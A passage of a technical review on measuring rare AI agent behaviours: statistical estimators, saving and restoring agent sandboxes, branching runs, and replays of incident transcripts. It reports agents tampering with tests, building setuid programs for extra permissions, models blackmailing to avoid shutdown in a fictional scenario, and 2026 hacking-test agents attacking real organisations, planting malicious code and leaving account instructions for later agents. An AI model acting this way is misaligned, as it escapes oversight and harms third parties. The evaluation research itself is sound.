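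The paper compared RareTrap with plain sampling in four configurations, running RareTrap five times in each. In every configuration, the average RareTrap estimate fell within the plain sample's 95% interval. This supports the method for rates that plain sampling can still measure, but the paper makes no accuracy claims for much rarer events. Sixteen of its 40 tests on open-weight models needed no stages, because at least a tenth of the first 200 prompts produced the behaviour.

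Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, test multilevel splitting at much lower probabilities. The input is random, the model always picks its most likely next token, and the rare event is that it picks a particular target token. They apply the random changes to the model's activations, the numbers inside the network from which it computes its next-token scores. The score for splitting is the target token's margin over its strongest competitor.

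The reference probabilities came from earlier work that ran small models, with one to four layers, on about 4.3 billion random inputs. The 256 target tokens had probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. A 1-in-a-billion event occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so the reference probabilities for the rarest tokens have a relative error of about 48%.

Splitting had less bias than the best existing method, which tended to overestimate, but its errors varied more from token to token. Splitting had lower squared error in the logarithm of the probability, while the older method scored better when underestimates carried a much larger penalty. Methods that searched directly for inputs producing the rare outcome often found none and returned an estimate of zero. Much of the remaining bias in splitting arises because the program samples activations from a fitted curve as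 a shortcut, and errors in the curve cause errors in the estimated probability.

Using the same samples to set the thresholds and then estimate the probability adds error. *SCARCE* (2026) learns its score from a model's internal states. It uses the mathematics behind the e-processes described earlier to limit how far the running estimate can rise across all the stages.

### From text to agents

| Method | Access it needs | What varies | Tested on |
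|---|---|---|---|
| Milestones (Højmark and colleagues) | Sampling and restorable states | The agent's run on a fixed task | Agents with tools |
| Expert best-of-N (Højmark and colleagues) | Token probabilities and an expert at every step | The agent's run on a fixed task | Agents with tools |
| Iterative unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | Model weights and gradients | The response to a fixed prompt | Texts of up to 50 tokens |
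| Weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Sampling from partial responses; internal activity for the best results | The response to a fixed prompt | Text only |
| Activation-space splitting (Parulekar and Liu) | Internal activations | The input | One next token |
| RareTrap (Eshra and colleagues) | Prompts and responses | The prompt | Text only |

Studies of rare agent misbehaviour usually estimate how often an agent misbehaves on a fixed task. RareTrap and activation-space splitting instead estimate how often an input drawn from some population triggers a behaviour, so they would not give the rate on a fixed task even if they worked on agents.

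Iterative unalignment could in principle be applied to agent runs. The environment responds to a given command in the same way whichever model issued it, so its probabilities cancel in the weight p/q, which depends only on the tokens the model wrote. But small differences between the proposal and the original model compound over a long run. Suppose their probabilities differ by about 5% per token, in ways unrelated to the outcome. Then 1,000 weighted runs of 50 tokens are worth about 880 equally weighted ones, and 1,000 weighted runs of 2,000 tokens are worth about seven. A long agent run can contain 100,000 tokens, so the proposal would have to match the original model almost exactly except at a few decisive points. The training in the tests also used 38,400 samples per event, and that many agent runs at $48 each would cost $1.8 million.

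Weighted ensembles look easier to transfer to agent runs. The checkpoints could be agent steps, and the researcher could group runs by a monitor's suspicion score. Copying a run would require copying the environment as well as the text, and the gain would depend on how well the monitor predicts later misbehaviour. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) already copies promising partial runs of agents and drops poor ones, but to improve the agents' performance, not to estimate a probability.

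Researchers cannot directly check an estimate of 1 in 10,000 for an expensive agent, but they can first try the same staged design on a more common outcome. In the test-tampering example, they might count every run in which the agent opens the test file after getting stuck, which happens in 1% of runs, or pick a harder task on which it happens in 5%. At 5%, 400 full runs give a reference estimate with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. That is precise enough to show that the staged estimate has missed a route that accounts for half of the cases, but not one that accounts for a tenth.

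## Measurements of saving and restoring an agent's state

Branching, splitting and comparisons from a shared prefix all need a saved state from which the agent can continue as if it had not been interrupted. For a chatbot, that state is just the conversation. An agent that runs commands also changes a computer, and part of the computer's state is not in the messages or the files.

### What has to be restored

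A continuation is the same run resumed only if the following match the original run at the branch point:

- the messages, including any summary that has replaced older ones
- the files, including installed packages and temporary files
- running processes and their memory, such as a web server that the agent started
- the terminal session, with its current directory and variables
- the clock, and the position in any sequence of random numbers
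- what was left of the step, token, time and spending limits
- outside services, such as databases and logged-in accounts

All parts of an agent's saved state have to come from the same moment. In *Crab*, which presents a system for saving agents' sandboxes, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that writes "a" to a file and then adds "b". If the file is restored to its state after the second command, but the agent's memory is restored to its state before that command, the agent adds "b" again and the file reads "abb".

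### Re-executing, copying and snapshotting

The simplest method is to rerun the recorded commands in a clean environment. This needs no model calls and no saved state beyond the log. However, it takes about as long as the commands originally took, and some commands may produce different results, such as a package download that may fetch a newer version.

Copying the files, or "committing" a container with a tool such as Docker, avoids re-executing the agent's earlier actions. This keeps edits and installed packages but loses running services, background jobs and the terminal session.

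A snapshot can also capture memory. CRIU, a Linux tool, saves running processes to disk, but the files have to be copied separately. A snapshot of a whole virtual machine captures more, but it has to save an entire operating system.

*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) timed these methods using recorded searches on SWE-bench Verified tasks. Each search had about 26 saves and 28 restores, as the agent repeatedly returned to earlier states to try something else.

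| Method | Average time to save | Average time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| Re-executing commands on a fresh copy of the files | 0.31 s | 14.2 s |
| CRIU plus copied files | 0.57 s | 0.61 s |
| Virtual machine snapshots (three systems) | 0.65 to 1.07 s | 0.42 to 2.57 s |
| DeltaBox | 0.011 s | 0.002 s |

DeltaBox is fast because it saves only what has changed. An average step changed 12% of the process memory and 0.005% of the files. To save a state, DeltaBox freezes the current layer of files, puts an empty layer on top for new changes, and keeps a frozen copy of the agent's process. To restore, it switches back to the old layers and starts a new process from the frozen copy. If it has discarded that copy to free memory, restoring from disk takes 9 milliseconds instead of 2.

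Yu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Shepherd*, measured how long it takes to make a second working copy of an environment. Shepherd took 134 to 143 milliseconds for container images between 42 MB and 5.8 GB, about a fifth of the time a Docker commit took. Copying everything took between 5 and 53 seconds. In an earlier comparison, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Systems Foundations for Agentic Exploration*, found that standard tools took longer as the amount of changed data grew. CRIU took 1.4 seconds to save and restore 2 GB of memory, and Docker took 6.9 seconds for 2 GB of files. An Amazon virtual machine took almost six minutes even with no added data.

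Most of these differences hardly matter for estimating a success rate, because each continuation needs only one restore. Four hundred restores at 14.2 seconds each take 95 minutes, which costs 13 cents at the $0.08 per hour that Anthropic's *Pricing* lists for running a hosted agent session. Re-execution is a problem mainly when the prefix contains a slow command, such as one that trains a model.

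Fast saving matters more when researchers don't yet know where they will branch and so have to save after every step. With 96 sandboxes on one machine, Wu and colleagues found that full snapshots after every turn made Claude Code's tasks take 3.78 times as long. But 70% to 87% of turns changed nothing that needed saving. Crab skips those turns and stayed within 1.9% of the normal running time. Its detector missed no changes in 2,063 hand-labelled turns.

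### What happens when processes are missing

Wu and colleagues also tested whether agents could still finish their tasks after a restore. For each agent, they took 100 tasks it had already solved, crashed each run once at a random point, restored it, and replayed the rest of the model's recorded output. The table shows how many tasks still succeeded.

| What was restored | Claude Code on Terminal-Bench | iFlow on Terminal-Bench | SWE-agent on SWE-bench |
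|---|---|---|---|
| Messages only | 13% | 8% | 9% |
| Messages and files | 28% | 42% | 100% |
| Messages, files and processes | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Copying only the files was enough on SWE-bench, where success depends on the final code and agents rarely leave processes running, but it broke most runs on Terminal-Bench.

Wu and colleagues also tested a live model, which can react to a damaged environment, on 50 Terminal-Bench tasks. With only the messages restored, it solved 28% of the tasks, compared with 6% in a replay, presumably because it rebuilt some of what was missing. With messages and files restored, it solved 34%, compared with 48% in a replay. Wu and colleagues suggest that the agent noticed the missing state and made corrections that disturbed the run further, though with 50 tasks this gap could be chance. Runs restarted from the beginning solved all 50 tasks, so a branching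 study that restored only messages and files would have estimated a success rate of about 34% instead of 100%.

DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, ran the same search method on Terminal-Bench with several ways of saving states. A system that saved files and process memory but not the full terminal session did worse than Docker, which saved only files. DAPLab attributes this both to slower saving and to the missing session confusing agents, so the result doesn't show how much the missing session alone mattered.

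### Crash recovery in Inspect and Hawk

Some evaluation tools can already save an agent's state, but the feature is meant for recovering from crashes. By default, Inspect, AISI's framework for running evaluations, saves a state at the first break between turns after every 500,000 tokens. According to UK AISI's *Agent Checkpointing*, each save contains the messages, the event history, the usage counted against the main limits, and the files in chosen folders (by default, the home folder). It leaves out running processes, open connections, memory and anything in a folder called ".cache".

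METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, runs Inspect on a platform called Hawk. According to METR's *Checkpointing & resume*, Hawk doesn't save an agent's state by default, but saves it every ten minutes once the feature is turned on. The saved state includes no sandbox files unless the task or the researcher lists them. Most agents don't support saving yet, and Hawk saves nothing for them and gives no error, so METR advises a short trial before any run of several days.

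Crash recovery needs one continuation from the latest save, while branching needs several from a chosen step, each in its own copy of the environment. Both tools resume an unfinished run from its latest save, so branching with either would take extra code. Inspect also deletes the saves after a successful evaluation unless the researcher changes a setting.

The two purposes also differ in which settings a researcher may change. METR lists time, token and cost limits among the settings that are safe to change before resuming. The saved state will still load after such a change, but continuations with a higher limit no longer estimate the success rate under the original limit.

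Crash recovery can bias even an ordinary study if the agent causes the crashes. Suppose 40% of runs succeed, 40% fail and 20% crash because the agent used up the machine's memory. The success rate is 40% if crashes count as failures. It rises to 50% if the recovery tool resumes each crashed run from before the agent's mistake until it finishes, and these runs then succeed as often as the runs that never crashed.

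### What a continuation costs in tokens

Restoring a state avoids paying for the prefix's model calls again, but every call in the continuation must still include the prefix's text. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists the December 2026 prices for Claude Fable 5.2, per million tokens, as $8 for ordinary input, $10 for input that the server stores in the cache for five minutes, $0.20 for input read from the cache, and $40 for output.

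Suppose the researcher branches after step 100 of the earlier example run, which has 200 steps that each add 2,000 tokens, 500 of them output.

| | With caching | Without caching |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 1 to 100 (the prefix) | $6 | $82 |
| Steps 101 to 200 (one continuation) | $10 | $242 |
| Part of the continuation spent re-reading the prefix | $4 | $160 |
| Full run | $16 | $324 |
| Saved by starting at step 100 | 38% | 25% |

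Skipping half the steps therefore saves well under half the money. The saving can be even smaller under other price lists. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists $1 per million cached tokens and doubles the input and cache prices for prompts above 272,000 tokens, a length this run passes at step 136. At these prices, the first half of the steps would account for only about a fifth of the cost.

Savings measured in tokens can be misleading because tokens differ in price. Wu and colleagues report that restoring states, rather than regenerating each prefix, cut the tokens for branched training runs by 40% to 64%. At Fable's prices, an output token costs 200 times as much as a token read from the cache.

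The table assumes that the prefix is still in the cache when the continuation starts. If the cache entry has expired, the first call has to store 200,000 tokens again, which costs $2 instead of 4 cents. If the first half of the run accounts for 20% of the variance, two continuations per prefix (counting the original ending as one) give the same precision as independent runs for 2.5% less money, but for 5% more if the cache has expired before the second continuation.

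Two practical details affect how often the cache works:

- **Timing.** Other requests can use a stored prefix only after the first response has started. Ten continuations launched together from an expired prefix would spend about $20 on their first reading of it. Starting one and waiting for its first response before launching the other nine would reduce this to about $2.40.
- **Identical text.** The cache works only up to the first difference. If a study compares two system prompts from a shared prefix, the server has to process the whole history again for the new prompt.

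Yu and colleagues tested this on eight Terminal-Bench tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5. When they copied a run, about 95% of the input came from the cache.

### How imperfect restoration biases an estimate

Extra continuations can't correct an error in the restored state, because every continuation starts with it. The error can bias a measured rate up or down. In the earlier example, 40% of runs got stuck on a failing test and the agent cheated in a quarter of those, for an overall rate of 10%. If a lost database process made tests fail in another 20% of continuations, the measured rate of cheating would rise to 15%. If the lost process were instead the one the agent would have tampered with, the measured rate would fall.

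Restoring a state hours or days later can cause problems. Logins may have expired, and the program on the other end of a network connection will no longer be in the same state, as Xu and colleagues point out. An agent might also notice that its recent files are a week old and suspect that it is being tested. Inspect doesn't count the time between a crash and the restart toward the time limit, but saves from its older versions resume with all usage reset to zero, so an agent restored after one hour of a three-hour limit would get four hours in total.

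Changes outside the sandbox can make continuations affect one another. If the first continuation deletes a record from a shared database, the second starts without it. Dong and colleagues state that DeltaBox does not undo changes on remote services. Its branches also share any files outside the task's code repository, so a continuation that writes there could affect the next. Yu and colleagues let the researcher supply an undo operation for actions such as database writes, but a sent email cannot be undone. Giving each continuation its own simulated copy of every service is safer for measurement.

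Some states can't be restored, and leaving those runs out can introduce selection bias. For example, Inspect won't resume a run if the saved folders contain a "setuid" program, which runs with its owner's privileges instead of the user's. An agent might build one to gain extra permissions. Suppose 5% of runs contain such a program, and the agent misbehaves in 60% of those and in 4% of the rest. The true rate is 6.8%, but it appears to be 4% if the runs that can't be restored are left out. To avoid this, each of these runs can stay in the average with its original ending as its only outcome, just like runs that end before the branch point.

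### Two checks

A researcher can check a restored state directly by comparing it with a record of the original, including file contents, running processes, open network ports, terminal variables and the clock. Another check is to run the next few recorded commands in a spare copy and see whether they produce the recorded output. The restored state must be compared with the original run because restored copies can all share the same error, as they did in Pakhomov and Nijkamp's experiment.

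The other check is statistical and can catch differences that nobody thought to record. The researcher saves the state before the agent's first step, restores it, runs the agent from there, and compares the results with those of ordinary runs. Any systematic difference must come from saving and restoring. But with 100 runs of each kind and a success rate near 50%, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 20 percentage points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. It also can't detect the loss of processes that the agent starts later.

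Repeating the comparison at the actual branch point solves the second problem and requires little new data, since a branched study already has each prefix's original ending and at least one restored continuation. If the researcher chose the branch point without using the ending, both are random samples of how the run could continue from that prefix, and their average difference should be zero. With one restored continuation per prefix and an average within-prefix variance of 0.20, the standard error of the average difference is 6.3 percentage points for 100 prefixes and 3.2 for 400.

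## Experiments that restart agents from the middle of a run

A researcher who has a saved state for every step of a run can measure how the agent's chance of success changed during the run. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this for failed coding runs in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, to find where each run went wrong rather than to estimate a success rate. Their results also show how many continuations such measurements need and how easily the choice of a branch point can mislead.

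### How the prefix-value study worked

The agent was a simple open-source coding program running Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, with a limit of 100 steps. It attempted 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified eight times each and succeeded in 68% of the 1,200 runs. It solved 77 of the tasks every time and never solved 28 of them. If the agent never solves a task, its chance of success cannot fall during a run, so Shen and colleagues took failed runs only from the 21 tasks with two to six successes, and at most three runs per task.

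To restore a state, they reran the recorded commands in a clean container and compared the outputs and changed files with the record. They dropped any run with an important difference, which left 47 failed runs. Each continuation received the recorded messages, a fresh random seed and whatever remained of the 100 steps.

Sampling 32 continuations at every step of a 75-step run would take 2,400 continuations. Shen and colleagues used an adaptive schedule instead:

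1. **Screening.** They sampled eight continuations from the start, from every fifth step up to step 50, from every tenth step after that, and from the step before the last.
2. **Bisection.** Where the success rate fell by at least 25 points between neighbouring points, they sampled eight continuations from the midpoint, then repeated this in the half with the larger drop until they had narrowed it to a single step. They did this for up to three drops per run.
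3. **Confirmation.** They raised the number of continuations to 32 on both sides of the largest drop.
4. **Point of no return.** They looked for the earliest step after which the agent almost never succeeded. A point with no successes in 24 continuations qualified, since its value is then probably below 10%.
5. **Judges' labels.** AI judges had read each transcript and named the step with the first mistake. Shen and colleagues sampled at least 16 continuations from just before and just after each of these steps.

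Measuring one run took 331 continuations on average, including 55 for the judges' labels. The 47 runs took 15,576 continuations in total, about 13 times the original 1,200 runs. In the earlier example with Claude Fable 5.2, a continuation from the halfway point cost $10. At that price, measuring one run would cost about $3,300.

### Where the chance of success fell

In 17 of the 47 failures, a single drop in the chance of success accounted for at least half of the loss. In the other 30, the chance declined gradually over many steps. The largest drop came at a median of 28% of the way through the run, and in 35 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit to the code.

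The step with the largest drop in success rate usually looked harmless. In one run on the plotting library Matplotlib, 9 of 32 continuations from step 5 succeeded. At step 6 the agent searched for a different part of the code because it had wrongly decided that the problem was there, and none of the 32 continuations from that point succeeded. Three of the four judges placed the first mistake at step 17, and the other placed it at step 49.

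Such mismatches were typical. The four main judges, all OpenAI models, gave 188 answers about the failed runs, but in only seven did they give a step inside the interval where Shen and colleagues had located the largest drop. A human annotator did so in 2 of 23 cases. The two newest judges also found a mistake in eight of ten successful runs.

The measured success rate did not fall at 107 of the 162 steps that the judges named. That count is approximate because, with 16 continuations on each side, a real drop of 10 points would not show up about a third of the time, and noise can also create a drop where there is none. A more informative result is that only nine of the 162 steps had a measured drop of 20 points or more.

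A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, gave similar results. Shen and colleagues ran 20,720 continuations of 60 of its failed runs. The largest drop came at a median of 27% of the way through the run, and 40 of the 60 failures were gradual. The judges named the right step in 14 of their 240 answers.

### How precisely continuations locate a drop

To test cheaper schedules, Shen and colleagues treated smoothed versions of the 47 curves as the truth, simulated the outcomes of continuations, and applied each schedule 20 times to every curve. They left out the continuations used to check the judges' labels, except in the last schedule, which starts from a label.

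| Schedule | Continuations per run | Found the exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 276 | 28% | 47% |
| Fewer screening points | 230 | 28% | 50% |
| Four continuations per screening point | 203 | 16% | 34% |
| No confirmation | 147 | 16% | 34% |
| Starting from a judge's label | 255 | 27% | 47% |

Taking fewer continuations at each screening point reduced accuracy, but spacing the points further apart did not. Judges' labels hardly helped, because the drop at the point labeled by the judge in the table was large enough to end the search in only 40 of 940 simulations.

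The low accuracy is partly due to how the runs fail. On artificial curves with one drop of at least 40 points, the method located the drop to within one step 94% of the time. But when a run's chance of success falls through many small drops, several are nearly tied for the largest, and which one appears largest is mostly luck.

Searching for the largest drop also exaggerates its size. Suppose the true success rate stays at 50% throughout a 75-step run, and screening runs eight continuations from each point it tests. It compares 13 pairs of neighbouring points, and each pair has a 23% chance of showing a drop of at least 25 percentage points, so about three false drops will appear, with an average size of 34 percentage points. Pooling 24 new continuations with the original eight on each side shrinks the estimate of a false drop to about 8 percentage points on average, while using only the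 new ones would shrink it to zero on average.

Shen and colleagues kept the original eight continuations. In 34 of the 47 runs, the drop they had tried to confirm shrank, and a different drop, which did not have 32 continuations on both sides, became the largest. The reported drops are therefore probably too large on average. Choosing the branch point with one set of continuations and estimating its value with another would fix this.

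### Restarts at points chosen for a high estimate

Shen and colleagues also used the curves to decide when an agent should start over. They defined the restart point as the first step where a fresh run, using only the remaining steps, seemed at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than continuing. Thirty of the 47 runs had such a point. Calculations from the recorded results suggested that restarting there would raise the success rate on these tasks from 44% to 57%. This estimate rests on the optimistic assumption that the agent never restarts a run that is about to succeed.

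The prediction was then tested with 240 real runs, eight for each restart point. Each run started the task from the beginning, with only the number of steps that would have remained at that restart point. The new runs succeeded 39% of the time, compared with a predicted 45% and an estimated 26% for continuing.

This shortfall is expected when researchers choose points for their high estimates. For 13 of the 30 runs, the restart point was step 0, before the agent had done anything. Restarting there is the same as continuing, so the true gain is zero. These points qualified only because the original eight runs on the task had done better than the continuations from its start. In the published results for each run, the whole shortfall comes from these 13 runs.

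| Restart point | Predicted | Observed in new runs | Estimate for continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 (13 runs) | 45% | 26% | 27% |
| Later (17 runs) | 45% | 49% | 25% |
| All 30 runs | 45% | 39% | 26% |

At the later points, restarting worked about as well as predicted. Its advantage over continuing may still be somewhat overestimated, because the rule also tends to select points where the estimate for continuing happened to be low, and nobody measured those points again.

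The same selection also affects the choice of tasks. For example, the agent solved one Django task in two of the original eight runs, so the task counted as medium difficulty, but all 24 new runs on it failed in the restart test. A task with a true success rate of 5% gets two or more successes in eight runs about 6% of the time, and a study that screens 150 tasks will probably include a few such cases.

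### What the controls could detect

Shen and colleagues tried to restore 94 runs, and 24 failed the comparison with the record, usually because a command had printed something random. The failures included 10% of the runs that had hit the step limit, but 40% of the longer runs that had ended with a submitted fix. The researchers replaced the dropped runs with others from the same group, which keeps the groups balanced but does not correct for any differences within a group between runs that can be restored and runs that cannot.

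Another 31% of the continuations used up their remaining steps and failed. This is not a bias relative to full runs, since an agent at step 60 of a 100-step run has only 40 steps left. But when the researchers gave ten of the runs a full 100 steps from every screening point, the largest drop moved later in four of them and earlier in none, so some late drops reflect a shortage of steps rather than a bad decision.

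Excluding crashed continuations can bias the estimates upwards. The researchers discarded 178 continuations in which the system had killed a process, typically for using too much memory, and sampled replacements. Most of the discarded continuations came from one task where the obvious wrong fix creates an endless loop, so many of them were probably failures.

To check the restart procedure, Shen and colleagues compared continuations from the start of five runs with the original runs on the same tasks. The continuations succeeded 14 times out of 40, while 18 successes would be expected from the original success rates. No task showed a significant difference, but with eight runs per task on each side, the test could detect a difference only if the two counts were at least five apart. The larger check described earlier, comparing restored continuations with the original endings, is impossible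 here because every restarted run had originally failed.

### What a sample of failed runs leaves out

A run with a promising prefix is less likely to fail, so a sample of failed runs contains too few promising prefixes. With B for the variance between prefixes and W for the variance within them, as before, the average prefix value over the failed runs of a task with success rate p is

W/(1 − p) = p − B/(1 − p)

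The earlier agent whose runs were nearly decided by the branch point had p = 0.5 and B = 0.20. Continuations from its failed runs would succeed only 10% of the time, compared with 50% for the agent overall. In studies of misbehaviour, continuing from runs that contain misbehaviour overestimates its rate. If 10% of runs contain misbehaviour and B is 0.02, continuations from prefixes of those runs will misbehave 30% of the time, assuming the branch point comes before the misbehaviour.

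The formula can also be turned around to estimate r, the share of the variance that the prefix has already settled:

r = 1 − (average prefix value over failed runs)/p

For each of ten runs, Shen and colleagues sampled eight continuations from the start and eight from nearly halfway through. The average success rate was 36% from the start and 24% from near the middle, so r is about a third, or closer to a half if p is the original runs' success rate of 45%. These estimates are rough because they come from only ten runs. But since the first half of a run accounted for only 25% to 38% of the cost in the earlier example, branching these agents halfway would save little or no money.

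According to the same formula, continuing failed runs from a step fixed in advance does no better, on average, than starting over. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, found that continuing does better when the step is chosen with hindsight. They took tasks that an agent operating a desktop computer had failed, and asked a language model to find the step where the agent first went wrong. They then continued from just before that step, from a randomly chosen earlier step, or from a step that a model recommended. For the same number of attempts, all three worked better than starting over, especially when there were few attempts.

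Just before its first error, an agent has made some progress and has not yet spoiled it, so it is in a good position to finish the task. The success rate of continuations from that step therefore overstates how often the agent succeeds when the starting point isn't chosen this way.

### Text the model wrote and text that someone inserted

Researchers can also branch a model's written reasoning, which is simpler than branching an agent because there is no environment to restore. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used a fictional scenario in which a model reads a company's emails and learns that an executive plans to shut the model down and is having an affair. For each of four models, they took 20 pieces of reasoning that had led to blackmail and sampled 100 continuations for each sentence. Because they selected only reasoning that led to blackmail, the results can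 show what influenced the decision but not how often the models blackmail.

One experiment compared two ways of introducing a thought, such as a doubt about the plan, partway through a run. The first was to insert a sentence that a person, another model or the same model had written in a different context. The second was to have the model continue from that point many times and keep a sentence that expressed the intended thought. The inserted sentences changed the rate of blackmail very little, while the model's own sentences had larger effects and in some cases eliminated it. The model also ignored about a quarter of the inserted sentences, compared with 11% of its own.

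An inserted sentence creates a prefix that the model would rarely or never reach by itself, so the value of that prefix is weak evidence about the model's normal behaviour. A sampled sentence avoids this problem, but its effect on the overall rate still depends on how often it occurs. Suppose a model expresses doubt at some point in 2% of continuations, and its blackmail rate is 10% after a doubt and 50% otherwise. The doubt lowers the rate by 40 percentage points when it occurs, but it lowers the overall rate by only 0.8 percentage points.

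Bang and colleagues used a separate policy to push successful runs off course, then tested whether agents could undo the mistakes. Without being told to recover, even the strongest agents rarely restored the earlier state, and one open-weight agent did so less than 1% of the time. Explicit instructions to recover raised the success rate by about 18 percentage points on average. These rates apply to injected errors in runs that had succeeded every time the researchers replayed them. The agents' own errors may be easier or harder to undo.

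Removing a sentence is harder than adding one because the model may write the same thing later. Macar and colleagues therefore counted how many times they had to resample before an idea stopped reappearing. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts, while plans took more. The researchers then measured each sentence's influence using only continuations in which its content never reappeared. By this measure, self-preservation statements had almost no effect on the decision, and planning sentences had a larger one.

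This filter depends on what happens after the branch point, which can cause bias. A model that is about to blackmail someone usually writes down a plan first, so discarding continuations that contain a plan also discards much of the blackmail. Some of the apparent influence of planning sentences may come from the filter. The self-preservation result is less vulnerable to this bias, which would normally have made the effect look larger.

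Macar and colleagues studied a different question, how a model decides whether to interview a job applicant, and took far fewer samples at each point. They used 500 pieces of reasoning for each version of a CV and sampled one continuation from each sentence, then grouped similar sentences and averaged their effects. As in the two-stage formula, estimating an average effect takes many prefixes rather than many continuations from each.

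### Branched runs in training

Developers also branch runs to train agents. In a common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the agent attempts a task several times, and training reinforces the runs that scored above the group's average. Every action in a run gets the same credit, even if only one mattered. When several continuations start from the same state, differences in their results must come from what happened after that state, so training can assign credit more specifically.

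Yu and colleagues tested restarting runs partway through with their Shepherd system. Another agent picked the turn where each run would branch, and the trainer sampled four extra continuations from there. They compared this with ordinary GRPO using the same amount of generation, and tested both on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0.

| Model | Before training | Independent runs | Branched runs |
|---|---|---|---|
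| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26.1% | 34.2% | 39.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B-A12B | 30.3% | 33.8% | 37.2% |

Branching added 5.2 points for one model and 3.4 for the other. The published spread around each score is 3 to 4 points, so the size of the advantage is uncertain, although its direction is the same for both.

Branched runs can improve training and still give a biased estimate of the success rate. Training uses differences between runs in a group, so an error that affects every run equally cancels out. Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time overall, but only 20% of the time from the chosen branch point. If one of five continuations from that point succeeds, training can still use what that run did differently, but the estimated success rate is 20%, which is 40 points too low.

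The best branch points for training also differ from those for measurement. Training benefits from states where the outcome is still open, and Yu and colleagues found that rewards varied more with branching. But a measured rate also has to include the runs whose outcomes are already settled. Finally, the scores in the table come from new, complete runs of the trained models, so they do not test estimates made from the branches.

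*Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, G2PO, that gets some of the same benefit without restoring any states. G2PO runs the agent eight times from the start and groups the moments when it received exactly the same observation, such as the same web page. It then averages the later results within each group and uses the average as the value of that state. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised the success rate from 72.8% under GRPO to 95.0% on simulated household tasks and from 56.8% to 71.2% on a shopping website. On AppWorld, where the model was larger and identical observations were rarer, the success rate rose from 24.8% to 27.6%.

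Wang and colleagues prove that averaging n results divides the variance by n if each result comes from a different, independent run. In practice, one run can visit the same state several times. If a successful run visits a page once and a failing run visits it four times, the average success rate across visits is 20%, although one of the two runs succeeded. Two agents with identical observations can also be in different situations. For example, one may have 12 steps left and the other only two.

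The method also discounts later rewards by 5% per step, so a success 20 steps away counts as 0.36 of a success. This may help the agent learn to finish quickly, but it means the calculated values are not success probabilities, however many runs are used. The eight runs still provide only eight outcomes for estimating the success rate on the whole task.

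## Case investigations that replay recorded transcripts

After an agent does something seriously harmful, investigators usually have only a few transcripts of it. To find out what caused the behaviour, they can restart the model from a point in the recorded run, as in the experiments above. The UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic both did this in 2026, after agents acted against real people and organisations during hacking tests. Their replays show what influenced an agent at a particular moment, but not how often agents reach that moment.

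### How often the original runs went wrong

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that the Institute ran 122 times in July 2026 with seven models. The agents had internet access, and the developers' safeguards against hacking were switched off. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, but a human maintainer rejected it.

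| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same count of nine runs for Mythos 5. The usual 95% interval for 9 out of 43 (21%) is 11% to 35%, but it assumes independent runs, and these were not independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The Institute stopped every run within an hour of the alert, so some runs may have ended before the agent misbehaved. In other runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that the task had no solution within the rules. The 21% is therefore the rate for this exercise, including its faults.

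### Anthropic's replays

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four other incidents in which Claude models attacked outside systems during hacking tests. According to their prompts, the agents had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. The incidents involved seven runs, and the main replays used one transcript each from Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model.

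The investigators cut a transcript at a chosen action, edited or added a passage, and let the model continue, usually for one to ten turns. A language model then graded the continuation. Replays of more than one turn restored the agent's messages and simulated everything else, with a Claude model making up the tools' responses, so no action reached a real system.

| Transcript | Where the replay started | Edit | Result |
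|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Action 67 of 1,881, just before it committed to its plan | Added signs that the target was real | Acted outside its sandbox about 45% of the time, with or without the edit |
| Mythos 5 | Near its harmful actions | Added a user message restating the task's scope | Stopped in 90% of replays if the message came last, 40% if it came three turns earlier, and 0% without it |
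| Internal research model | Action 1,238, where it had recognised a real company and stopped | None | Stopped within ten actions in 5.5% of replays |
| Opus 4.7 | During its attack on a real company | Added a record showing that the company was real | Acted against the company in 67% of replays, compared with 69% without the edit |
| Opus 4.7 | During the same attack | Added a notice that access was not permitted | Acted against the company in 23% of replays |

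Anthropic's text does not state how many replays were run for each result. The Opus 4.7 percentages are all multiples of 1/48, which suggests 48 replays per condition. With that many, the drop from 69% to 23% is far too large to be chance. The results for the scope message are multiples of 5%, so they may come from as few as 20 replays each. The difference between 90% and 40% would still be convincing, but the results for messages one, two and three turns earlier (55%, 45% and 40%) could easily differ by chance.

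The internal research model usually carried on with its attack when replayed from the point where, in the recorded run, it had recognised a real company and stopped. The recorded transcript alone would have made the model look more cautious than the replays suggest. Ten-action replays can't show how often it would have stopped later. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time. If only the same few runs would ever stop, the figure would stay near 5.5%. Anthropic is unsure which is closer to the truth.

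### UK AISI's replays

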